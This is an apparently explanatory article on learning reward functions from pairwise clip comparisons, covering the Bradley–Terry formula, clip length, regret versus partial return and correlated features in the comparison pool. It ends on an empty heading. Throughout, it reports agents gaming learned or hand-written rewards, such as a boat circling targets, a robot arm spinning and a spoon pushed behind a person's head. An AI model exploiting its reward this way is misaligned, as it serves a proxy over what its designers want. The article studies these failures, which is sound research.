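# How the choice of compared behaviour clips can bias a learned reward function toward superficial cues

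## How a reward function is learned from comparisons of behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error in an environment such as a video game, a simulated robot body or a real kitchen. At every step the agent receives an observation, such as the current game screen or the angles of a robot's joints, and picks an action. A reward function then gives a number for that step, high for good steps and low for bad ones. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to make the total reward as large as possible. A trajectory is the full record of what an agent observed and did in one episode. A segment, or clip, is a stretch of consecutive steps cut from a trajectory, and its length is its number of steps.

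Many systems use a reward function learned from human judgements rather than one written by hand. People look at pairs of behaviours and say which is better, and a program called the reward model learns from their answers to score any behaviour. How well this works depends a good deal on which behaviours people see, for how long, and in what pairs.

### Why people compare instead of writing a reward

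Hand-written reward functions can easily reward the wrong behaviour. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, it scored about 20 percent more on average than human players.

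*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) still calls human-designed rewards "frequently misaligned" with what their designers want. It gives the example of simulated traffic rewarded for its mean velocity, where vehicles may learn to block highway on-ramps. Designers often make the problem worse by adding smaller rewards along the way when success is too rare to learn from. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), these added rewards are more open to spurious correlations because they reward behaviour that usually accompanies the goal but has no value of its own.

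People can also demonstrate the task, but some tasks are too hard for them to demonstrate. For example, few people could show a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body how to move. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) compare the human to a sports coach, who cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still give useful feedback.

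OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". A simulated robot learned to do one from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which multiplied backward rotation by a factor involving height, velocity and sliding. The robot trained on that reward also did a backflip, but they judged it much less elegant.

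### The procedure, step by step

The backflip came from a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. The project's paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), set out a training loop that much of the later work still follows.

The agent starts with an untrained policy and acts more or less at random. A program cuts segments out of the resulting trajectories, picks pairs of them and shows each pair to a rater as two videos, each 1 to 2 seconds long. Clips lasted 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps) in the robotics tasks and 25 steps in the Atari games. Most raters were contractors who received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took 3 to 5 seconds on an average pair. Their instructions were to choose the clip in which better things happen, with the added rule, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip."

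A rater can choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". The database records a weight of 1 for the chosen clip and 0 for the other, or one half for each if the rater calls a tie. It excludes comparisons that the rater answers with "can't tell".

Next comes the fitting. The rater has judged a whole clip, but the agent needs a reward for each single step. Christiano and colleagues bridge the gap by addition. They assume that each step carries a hidden reward, and that the rater's chance of choosing a clip grows with the sum of those rewards over the clip. Write $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the reward model's number for the observation and action at step $t$. The predicted probability that the rater prefers clip A to clip B is then

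$$\hat P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^A, a_t^A)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^A, a_t^A) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^B, a_t^B)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning pairwise choices into scores. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to estimate who will win from the gap between two players' ratings. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the sum of rewards inside a clip its partial return, because it leaves out whatever comes before and after the clip.

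The fitting procedure adjusts the reward model to make the rater's actual answers as probable as it can. Formally it minimises the cross-entropy loss, with $\mu(A)$ and $\mu(B)$ for the weights that the database holds:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(A,B,\mu)} \left[\, \mu(A) \log \hat P(A \succ B) + \mu(B) \log \hat P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

In a comparison of two three-step clips, the reward model might give the steps of clip A 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a total of 1.0, and the steps of clip B 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3, a total of 0. The predicted probability that the rater prefers A is then $e^{1}/(e^{1}+e^{0}) = 2.718/3.718$, or about 0.73. If the rater chooses A, the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If the rater chooses B, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31, and the fitting procedure reduces it by raising B's total relative to A's.

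When the rater prefers clip B to clip A, the loss falls if B's total reward rises or A's falls. Since the formula contains only these totals, raising the reward of any step in B lowers the loss at the same rate, and so does lowering the reward of any step in A. The rater doesn't mark which step decided the choice, or which feature of that step mattered. If the fitting recovers that feature at all, it does so over many comparisons, by raising the reward for whatever is common in chosen clips and rare in rejected ones.

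People make careless mistakes even when the difference between clips is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues added to the prediction a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random. In the example, this lowers the prediction from 0.73 to 0.71. No prediction can then fall below 0.05, which limits how much one mistaken answer can change the reward model. They also trained several reward models on different random resamplings of the answers and averaged the results.

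In the last step, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to collect as much predicted reward as possible. As the agent improves, it produces new trajectories, and clips from these go to the rater. All parts of this loop run at the same time. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each.

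Alongside the human raters, Christiano and colleagues used a synthetic one, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Program-generated labels are cheap and repeatable, and later researchers have relied on them heavily. However, they don't reproduce the errors people make when a clip looks better than it is, because the program compares the true rewards directly. Human labels can also work better than the program's. They did on a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions told raters to prefer a robot that stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint for learning to move.

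The core of the method has hardly changed. Two recent methods for learning from preferences, *PrefO2O* (2026) and *UBP2* (2026), both use the Bradley–Terry model to fit a reward that is summed over each segment. The rater may now be a machine, as in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), where a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, labels scenes from a simulated robot arm. For chatbots, the two behaviours are two written responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that the reward model is then often a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of text.

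### What has to be decided before anyone compares anything

Someone has to choose the pairs, because the formula doesn't determine them. The pairs come from a set of behaviours called the pool. The sampling scheme is the rule that determines which behaviours enter the pool, how segments are cut from them, and which pairs the rater sees and when. Creating a set of comparisons involves at least six choices.

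The most obvious choice is clip length, which can run from one step to a whole episode. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a trade-off: long clips give the rater context but leave it unclear which part determined the preference, while single steps are easy to learn from but tedious or impossible to judge. Doubling the clip length also halves the number of comparisons, because a rater who can watch N steps in total can compare only N/(2L) pairs of L-step clips. This calculation comes from *SP3O* (2026), a method that trains directly on segment preferences without a reward model. Christiano and colleagues found longer clips more useful per clip but less useful per frame. For one experiment in *STAIR* (2025), the researchers themselves labelled clips of 20 steps, or about a second, whereas Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use whole trajectories because they distrust the usual assumptions about how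 people judge fragments.

Christiano and colleagues could not reset their environments to any state they liked, so the two segments in a comparison generally started from different states, which they say "complicates the interpretation of human comparisons". If one clip opens with the robot upright and running and the other with the robot on its back, a rater may prefer the first because of what the robot did or merely because of where it started. To address this, the Atari instructions told raters not to care how the agent had got into its situation. It is unclear whether people can follow such an instruction, although Christiano and colleagues report that their algorithm coped with the different starting states. The difficulty largely disappears when both clips start from the same state, because the value of that state is the same for both. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models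 for RLHF* (2025) shows that this value cancels out of the comparison when preferences follow regret, a measure of how far a segment's decisions fall short of the best possible ones.

A third choice is which policies produce the behaviour. In the 2017 robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained network, and the rest came from the agent as it learned. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) mixed random actions into an expert policy at varying rates to produce behaviour ranging from expert to very poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues usually compare the current agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy that a designer considers safe. These pools differ widely, and a reward model can only learn distinctions that are present in its pool.

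The simplest way to pair clips is at random. Christiano and colleagues instead drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which their reward models disagreed most. Other methods in the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues favour pairs that are easy to compare, or unlike the pairs already asked about. *STAIR* deals with pairs whose clips come from different stages of a task, such as a robot reaching for a handle in one clip and pulling it in the other.

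Researchers can collect all the comparisons before training starts or keep collecting them as the agent changes. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting them, at a decreasing rate, and found that using only comparisons from the beginning could lead to bizarre behaviour.

The last choice is which answers raters may give. Some researchers allow ties and some do not. Letting raters decline to answer reduces noise, but it also removes the situations that people find hardest to read from the data. The 2017 instructions for a pendulum task told raters to expect many "can't tells" where the pendulum had swung off the side of the screen. The reward model would get little guidance about those moments, though the agent could still spend time in them.

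### Superficial cues and reward misidentification

Suppose a rater wants a household robot to wash dishes, and compares pairs of clips of it at the sink, preferring the clip with more clean plates. Washing plates takes running water, so say that in 97 of every 100 pairs the preferred clip also shows more running water. A reward model that scores only running water will then agree with the rater on 97 of every 100 pairs.

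Running water is a superficial cue here, meaning a feature that predicts raters' choices within the pool but is not what makes the behaviour good. Researchers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons, which are pairs they kept back from the fitting. This test will not expose the cue, because the held-out pairs normally come from the same pool, where water and clean plates still go together. When the robot trains on the learned reward, it can get a high score by leaving the tap running over a stack of dirty plates.

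Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification. The reward model predicts held-out comparisons well, but an agent that optimises it behaves badly by the true standard. They studied it using program-generated labels on whole trajectories, so neither short clips nor human error can explain their results. Optimisation causes a distribution shift, which means the reward model has to score behaviour that differs from the behaviour it was trained on. No clip in the dishwashing pool showed water running for an hour without any washing, so no rater could reject that behaviour.

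A reward model can use any information in its input. In the 2017 Atari experiments, the screen displayed the player's score, which a reward model could have used to predict the reward without learning anything about the game. Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black rectangle, which they could do because they already knew about this shortcut.

Knox and colleagues look for the source of error in the individual clip, which leaves out how good the situation was at the start and at the end. Tien and colleagues look for it in the pool of clips, where causes of good behaviour and features that merely correlate with it appear together so regularly that raters' answers don't reveal which is which. Others look to the rater, who can judge only by what is visible and, as Kaufmann and colleagues report, leans towards whatever is easy to judge.

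## The view that short clips hide what makes behaviour good

The reward-learning formula of Christiano and colleagues counts only the reward inside each clip. Knox and colleagues think that people also consider where a clip starts and where it ends. In football, few people would call all ten-second clips without a goal equally good. A striker alone in front of the keeper is in a better position than one stuck in their own half, even if the clip stops before the shot.

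### Partial return and regret

Write $r_t$ for the true reward at step $t$ of a clip with $L$ steps, so that the clip's partial return is $\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} r_t$.

To bring in the start and the end, Knox and colleagues use the state value $V^*(s)$, which is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would still earn from state $s$. At the start of the clip, the best possible behaviour would earn $V^*(s_0)$. The agent instead collects the partial return and ends up in state $s_L$, from which it can earn at most $V^*(s_L)$. The shortfall is the clip's regret:

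$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \left[\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} r_t + V^*(s_L)\right]$$

Regret is zero if every action in the clip was a best action, and positive otherwise. This version suits tasks without chance. When chance affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues compare each action's expected result with the best expected result from the same state, so a bad decision still counts as bad even if it turns out well. For example, a clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return but also some regret.

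Both preference models turn these scores into probabilities with the logistic function, $\text{logistic}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. If raters judge by partial return, the probability that they prefer clip A to clip B is the logistic of A's partial return minus B's, which is a shorter form of the usual formula. If they judge by regret, the probability is the logistic of B's regret minus A's.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In clip A, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In clip B, the car starts out in danger but escapes with only a scrape. They give no state values for the example, so we can suppose that a crash has a reward of -100, a scrape has a reward of -1, and nothing else affects the reward.

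| | Clip A: speeding at the wall | Clip B: escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
| Value of the start state | 0 | −1 |
| Value of the end state | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 − (0 − 100) = 100 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 |

Clip B starts at −1 because even a perfect driver could not have avoided the scrape. Under partial return, the probability that a rater prefers the car about to crash is logistic(0 − (−1)), or 0.73. Under regret, it is logistic(0 − 100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Real raters would be less consistent, but most would surely choose clip B.

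If evaluators prefer clip B to clip A, the fitting procedure has to raise B's total reward relative to A's. It could sensibly lower the reward for driving fast at a wall, but it could also raise the reward for scraping along one, because the scrape appears only in the chosen clip. This single comparison provides no basis for favouring the first solution.

### What raters go by when the deciding moment is missing

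The difficulty is greatest when reward is rare. For example, the outcome of a 100-step episode may depend entirely on whether a robot's gripper closes on a cup at the last step. Only one of the 91 possible 10-step clips includes that step. If a program draws both clips of a pair at random, the probability that neither includes it is (90/91)², or about 98 percent.

The worst case is when the deciding step comes last. A deciding step in the middle of the episode would appear in 10 of the 91 clips, and about 79 percent of pairs would miss it. Longer clips help surprisingly little when the deciding step is the last one. Only one of the 51 possible 50-step clips includes that step, so about 96 percent of random pairs still miss it.

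The two clips in each of those pairs have the same partial return. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) also object in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* that if reward comes only at the goal, partial return rates all clips that fall short of it as equally good, however much they contributed. In the 5,000 samples they plotted from a simulation of a robot picking objects from a bin, reward came mainly at completion, whereas regret was spread more evenly over the episode.

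A rater who has to choose between clips that don't show what makes the behaviour good must go by something else. That may be a useful cue, such as the gripper being closer to the cup, which makes success more likely, or a superficial one, such as the arm moving more smoothly. The fitting procedure treats both cues the same way.

Even a useful judgement can mislead the reward model. If raters prefer clips that end near the cup, the model may learn to reward every step spent near it. The agent can then collect reward by hovering there without ever grasping the cup.

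Knox and colleagues did not experimentally test the argument that short clips lead a learned reward function to rely on superficial cues. Their proofs and measurements address the more general problem of fitting a preference model that doesn't match how raters choose.

### What could be learned from unlimited labels

Knox and colleagues first consider an ideal case in which raters follow a preference model exactly and compare every possible pair of clips of a given length infinitely many times. The preference model is identifiable if a reward function that fits all these answers always has the same optimal policies as the true one.

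They prove that regret is identifiable. A clip has zero regret if and only if every action in it is a best action, so these clips tie for first place when raters rank all clips by regret. Any reward function that reproduces the ranking must put the same clips first, and those clips show which actions are best in each state. The proof holds for clips of any length, whether or not the raters' answers contain random errors.

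They describe three kinds of failure for partial return. The first occurs when raters make no errors and always choose the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Suppose an agent can leave a starting state directly, at a reward of −10, or by a two-step detour. If each detour step has a reward of −4, the detour totals −8 and is better. If each has a reward of −6, the detour totals −12 and the direct exit is better.

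Suppose raters compare one-step clips. In both versions, they prefer any detour step to the direct exit, because −4 and −6 are both higher than −10, and they judge the detour steps equal. Their answers are the same in both versions, so no number of them is enough to determine which route is best.

With −4 per step, the direct exit has a regret of −8 − (−10) = 2 and the first detour step has none. With −6 per step, the first detour step has a regret of 2 and the direct exit has none. A rater who judges by regret therefore reverses their preference between the two versions, but only because they know what comes after the clip.

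Two-step clips would solve this case because they show the whole detour. But for any fixed clip length, Knox and colleagues can construct a task in which the detour is one step longer than the clip, so no clip length works in every task. Longer clips did still help the partial-return formula in their simulations.

A second example involves chance. A safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one is equally likely to win or lose, with a loss giving −10. The risk is worth taking if a win gives 11, but not if it gives 9. In both cases, raters who go by partial return rank the win first, the safe action second and the loss third.

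Under partial return, random errors in raters' choices can make the two versions of the detour example distinguishable. The formula predicts that raters choose a detour step over the direct exit 99.8 percent of the time in one version and 98.2 percent in the other, and unlimited data would reveal that difference. But this works only if people's mistakes follow the formula precisely, and Knox and colleagues call reliance on such noise "an undesirable crutch".

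The second kind of failure can occur even without noise, in tasks where episodes vary in length, such as reaching a goal. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes the total reward of both clips in a pair by the same amount, because they have the same length, so the predicted answers stay the same. But the best behaviour can change completely. With a reward of −1 per step, the agent should reach the goal as fast as possible, and with +1 per step it should never get there.

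The third kind arises with one-step clips and concerns how much future rewards count. Reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor, a number that shrinks rewards more the further off they are. A one-step clip contains no later rewards to shrink, so under partial return the answers can't be used to infer this factor, although it often determines which policy is best.

These failures can all occur without a superficial cue. A poor choice of behaviours can't explain them either, because the raters in these proofs see every possible pair. The detour example shows that the information needed to choose the right reward can be missing from all the clips of a given length.

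### The delivery game

To find out how people judge clips, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants compared clips from a game in which a delivery van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either event ends the episode.

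The researchers taught participants the rules, with rewards expressed in dollars, and let them drive the van themselves. Each participant then saw 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips and, for each pair, chose one clip, "same" or "can't tell". The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which partial return and regret disagree.

The researchers removed 58 people who did badly on a test of the rules, and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences. This filter was severe, so the results describe people who understood the task well.

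Knox and colleagues then measured how well each formula predicted answers they had held back, using the same cross-entropy loss as reward learning, where lower is better. Guessing at 50 percent gives a loss of 0.693. Partial return scored 0.620 and regret 0.573. Regret predicted the answers clearly better, but neither formula predicted them well. The partial-return formula gave people's actual answers a probability of about 54 percent, and regret about 56 percent.

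A more flexible formula, with separate weights for the start value, the partial return and the end value, reached 0.548. Scaled so that partial return has a weight of 1, the end value had a weight of 0.94 and the start value −0.53. Pure regret would require weights of 1 and −1, and pure partial return would require zero for both. So these people weighted the end value almost as heavily as the rewards inside the clip, but weighted the start value only about half as much as regret requires. *SP3O* uses another formula between the two.

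The half-weight on the start matters because a rater who doesn't fully allow for a lucky start will credit the agent for a good situation it did nothing to bring about. A reward model may then learn to reward superficial features of that situation.

Knox and colleagues also trained reward functions on the human answers and computed the best behaviour for each. Both formulas always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 preferences or more, but the regret formula did so more often than the other with 18 to 90.

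The difference was much larger in the first batch of data, which made up 79 percent of the total. On a scale where 1 is the best possible driving and 0 is random driving, regret scored 0.999 and partial return scored −12.7. The researchers collected a second batch specifically to help partial return. It included pairs in which one clip ended the episode earlier than the other.

When they later removed only the pairs with these early endings, partial return fell back to −12.7. In the first batch, both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before the episode ended, so people's answers could not show whether an extra move was good or bad. This is the added-constant problem again, now with human labels, and it does not involve superficial cues.

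The setup left little room for superficial cues in any case. The learned reward was a weighted sum of six features, such as road surface and sheep, which matched the six things that affect the true reward. A reward model that takes video as input can pick up on lighting, posture or smooth movement, but this one had no irrelevant features to use. The study is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards inside a clip, but it doesn't measure how often this leads a reward model to rely on a superficial cue.

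### Whether raters can recognise good play

Regret also relies on the demanding assumption that raters know roughly what the best possible behaviour is, because they have to judge how far a clip falls short of it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this, and they designed the delivery game so that bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is often hard to work out. Regret still predicted people's answers better. But these participants had learned the exact rewards and driven the van themselves, unlike the contractors who judged the robot clips in 2017.

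Learning with the regret formula also works less well if raters don't follow regret. Knox and colleagues tested mismatches in 100 simulated grid worlds with program-generated labels. Fitting the partial-return formula to regret-based labels worked better than fitting the regret formula to labels based on partial return. The regret formula did best when the labels followed regret, but a mismatch seemed to hurt it more. They add that training raters or changing the interface could bring raters closer to a chosen formula, which *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* explores.

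A second objection is that the best possible behaviour may be the wrong standard. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh, Knox and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, so a rater who assumes perfect driving will prefer it. An agent that learns from this preference but still drives imperfectly may drive off the cliff.

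Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the best possible behaviour in the regret formula with the behaviour the rater expects of the agent. In a study with human raters, they changed people's preferences by changing those people's beliefs about the agent's abilities. This suggests that a rater with the same goals can judge the same clip differently depending on what they have heard about the agent. In separate experiments with program-generated labels, assuming a perfect agent often led to worse policies.

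Cho and colleagues object to a related simplification in the usual way of computing regret, which scores each action as if the agent would behave perfectly afterwards, regardless of which policy produced the clip. Suppose a weak policy does better by going left, because it can't handle what lies to the right, while a strong policy does better by going right. If the data don't record which policy made which clip, the two preferences appear to contradict each other, and the learning program may treat the difference as chance. Cho and colleagues propose labelling each clip with its policy.

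Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by showing whole trajectories. If two trajectories start and end in the same states, and chance plays no part, the start and end values cancel out, so partial return and regret rank the trajectories the same way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this equivalence to justify labelling whole trajectories by their total reward. They accept the usual drawback that long clips make it harder to tell which steps led to the preference.

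### When the wrong formula does little harm

If people don't judge clips by partial return, it is surprising that methods based on it work as well as they do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*.

Suppose raters judge clips by regret but researchers fit the usual formula. Regret, like partial return, is a sum over steps. Each step adds the negative of the action's advantage, which is zero for a best action and negative for a worse one. The fitting procedure therefore learns the advantage, and the researchers unknowingly use it as a reward.

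If the learned advantage is exact, this does no harm. The best action in every state gets 0 and all others get less, so an agent can reach the highest possible total, 0, only by always taking a best action. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true reward.

Learning from the advantage can even be easier than learning from the true reward. In the car example, the steps towards the wall would get −100 in total before the crash, so the agent would get the penalty at the moment of its mistake. In 100 simulated grid worlds, agents learned faster from the advantage, even when they used an approximation of it fitted to program-generated labels.

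Approximation does cause errors, however, and the worst ones affect when an episode ends. Adding a constant to the reward for every step still leaves the predicted answers unchanged, so the best action in a state may get slightly more or less than 0. If any series of steps that returns the agent to where it started has a positive total, the agent can repeat that loop forever and collect unlimited reward. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the episode, whether or not it should.

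Knox and colleagues tested this prediction in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, again with program-generated labels. They compared agents trained on the learned advantage as if it were a reward with agents that simply took the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the better performer was the one expected from the loops. The boat in CoastRunners circled in a loop of this kind, although its reward was hand-written.

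A partial remedy is to include clips that continue after an episode ends, with a reward of 0 for the extra steps, which brings the best action's number closer to 0 but not all the way. Without such clips, the usual formula performed poorly in tasks where episodes vary in length. Knox and colleagues warn against blindly trusting partial return, because an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode often remains.

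They also suggest that chatbot training can be understood as learning an advantage. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) bases a training method on regret, on the grounds that people giving feedback think ahead and imagine alternatives.

This explanation's relevance to superficial cues depends on the raters. In the 2023 experiments, a program calculated regret exactly and used it to label the clips. The usual formula did fairly well because the labels contained good information about the quality of each decision. A person who prefers the smoother robot arm because the clip stopped before the grasp provides no such information. The reward model will then learn to reward smoothness, and switching from partial return to regret will not correct it.

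## The view that the pool of compared behaviours confuses causes with correlates

A longer clip can show a grasp that a shorter one leaves out, but extra length doesn't help if good behaviour and a superficial cue always appear together in the clips the rater compares. On this view, the pool is at fault, and the remedy is to include pairs in which one appears without the other.

### Two features that always move together

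Take the dishwashing robot again, and suppose the reward model uses only two features of each behaviour. The cause, $x$, is the number of plates washed, and the cue, $z$, is the number of litres of water run. The learned reward is

$$\hat r = a\,x + b\,z$$

and the fitting procedure has to find the weights $a$ and $b$. The rater cares only about plates, so the right weights are $a = 1$ and $b = 0$.

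The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference in reward between the two behaviours, which is $a\,\Delta x + b\,\Delta z$. Suppose every extra plate takes exactly one extra litre. Then $\Delta x = \Delta z = d$ in each pair, and the difference in reward is $(a+b)\,d$.

The labels can therefore determine $a+b$, but not $a$ or $b$ separately. A reward of 1 per clean plate fits perfectly, as does a reward of 1 per litre, or a reward of 2 per litre with a penalty of 1 per clean plate. All three make identical predictions for every pair in the pool, including the held-out ones, so neither more pairs from the same pool nor more careful raters would separate the two weights.

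Suppose the pool also includes pairs in which one behaviour washes one more plate with one litre less water. Here $\Delta x = 1$ and $\Delta z = -1$, so the difference in reward is $a - b$. If raters follow the formula, erring as often as it predicts, the old pairs give $a+b=1$ and the new ones give $a-b=1$, so $a=1$ and $b=0$. If raters never err, the new pairs show only that $a-b$ is positive, but that is enough to rule out a reward for water alone.

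*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves a general version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Its guarantee for the fitted weights covers only the directions in which the compared items differ. In the example, moving weight from plates to water leaves the measured error at zero. The paper also constructs cases in which a policy that follows the fitted reward falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. It proposes pessimism about actions that the data rarely cover. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) likewise notes that several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data.

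### Whole trajectories and correct labels

The best experimental evidence for this view comes from Tien and colleagues. For each of several simulated tasks, they made a pool by mixing random actions into an expert policy at rates of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent. A program compared all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 whole trajectories and always marked the trajectory with the higher true reward as preferred.

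A neural network learned a reward function from these labels, and a standard algorithm then trained a new policy on it for a million steps. In Reacher, one of the tasks, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target without using much force. In Feeding, a robot must bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. The held-out test used 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories.

| | Reacher | Feeding |
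|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | 0.966 | 0.976 |
| Success rate, trained on the learned reward | 0.100 | 0.603 |
| Success rate, trained on the true reward | 0.827 | 0.990 |
| Learned reward earned by the two policies | 45.0 v 3.4 | 277.2 v 124.0 |
| True reward earned by the two policies | −42.7 v −5.6 | −27.4 v 128.9 |

A policy can also fail because reinforcement learning didn't find the behaviour that the reward favours. The fourth row rules this out as the main explanation, because in both tasks the learned reward gave the worse policy a much higher total than it gave the policy trained on the true reward. The policy trained on the learned reward also did poorly on true reward in Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to touch down gently. The reward model correctly predicted 94.3 percent of held-out comparisons, but the resulting policy earned −747, compared with 179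 for the policy trained on the true reward.

A mismatched preference formula can't explain these failures either, because the program judged trajectories by the sum of their rewards. The reward model's inputs also contained all the information needed to calculate the true reward.

### The spinning arm and the spoon behind the head

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun it very fast. The reward model had correctly learned that a folded arm is worse than one that reaches the target. But high-reward states in the pool tended to have slightly higher joint speeds, so the reward model had also put a small positive weight on speed.

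A small weight on speed hardly affects comparisons within the pool. If a learned reward gives 1 point for reaching the target and 0.02 points per unit of speed, and speeds in the pool range from 0 to 5, speed adds at most 0.1 points. The reward model therefore still gets nearly every comparison right. But an agent that spins at a speed of 100 gets 2 points from speed alone, twice the reward for reaching the target.

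Optimisation turns this small error into a large one. The reward for reaching is limited because the fingertip can't get closer to the target than zero distance, but the arm can keep spinning faster. An agent seeking more reward will therefore move towards speeds that the pool never contained. Tien and colleagues confirmed that the spinning policy had left the reward model's training distribution. They also found other wrong weights in the Reacher model, including a reward for force at one of the joints, so speed was probably not the only cause.

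The Feeding robot moved its spoon past the person's mouth and even behind their head. Suppose $y$ is the spoon's front-to-back position in centimetres, with the mouth at 0 and negative numbers in front of the face. The true reward penalises distance from the mouth, so it contains a term like $-|y|$. As long as the spoon stays in front, $-|y|$ equals $y$. For example, both are −10 when the spoon is 10 centimetres in front of the mouth. When it is 10 centimetres behind the mouth, $-|y|$ is still −10, but $y$ is +10.

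Most trajectories in the pool approached the mouth from the front, so in nearly all pairs the cause and the cue differed by the same amount, as in the two-feature example. The reward model learned to reward $y$. Its reward kept rising behind the mouth, where a correct reward would fall. Removing irrelevant features from the input would not have solved this problem, because the spoon's position was relevant to the task.

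*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same mechanism for text, where optimising a partly spurious reward can favour unacceptable outputs.

Tien and colleagues tried to fix this by penalising the agent for straying from the behaviour in the pool. They trained a second network to recognise unfamiliar states and subtracted a penalty based on its output from the reward. Performance got worse, apparently because the agent found ways to exploit the penalty too. They still think other versions of the idea could work.

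### Features, noise and model size

If correlated features cause the fault, removing them should help. Tien and colleagues found that it did in Reacher, where the distractor features were the arm's joint angles and speeds and the target's coordinates, none of which directly affects the true reward. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number of distractors removed. In Feeding, removing the distractors didn't help, as one would expect if the main problem was the sign of $y$.

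Hiding relevant features from the reward model greatly reduced task success. When the Feeding reward model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4.0 percent of the time, compared with 97.3 percent when the reward model could observe everything. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without observing the food, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to carry out the task.

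The 0.973 is far above the 0.603 in the main Feeding experiment. A larger reward network probably explains the difference, because Feeding with all 52,326 pairs was the only case where larger networks steadily improved results. In Reacher, increasing the network's size helped at first, but performance eventually fell below that of the smallest network. Larger networks also did worse with little data. The failures therefore depend on the network as well as the pool, and the Feeding result looks less robust than the Reacher one.

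Label errors made the learned policies worse, often without lowering accuracy on the held-out test. Tien and colleagues simulated several kinds of rater. Some chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, while others gave less weight to early events, skipped pairs in which both behaviours were poor, or made mistakes on 10 percent of pairs. The first kind mislabelled fewer than 3 percent of pairs, yet the resulting policies did far worse than those trained with error-free labels, even though test accuracy was at least as high. Some models with 99.5 percent validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5 percent.

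Tien and colleagues help explain this by comparing the reward functions directly with EPIC, a measure that is 0 if two reward functions favour the same behaviour and larger the more they differ on a given set of states. On states from the Feeding pool, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from error-free labels, at 0.136 against 0.165. On states that agents reached during training, the noisy-label reward was further from the true reward, at 0.164 against 0.130, so any test drawn from the pool would have ranked the wrong model higher.

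### When more data helped

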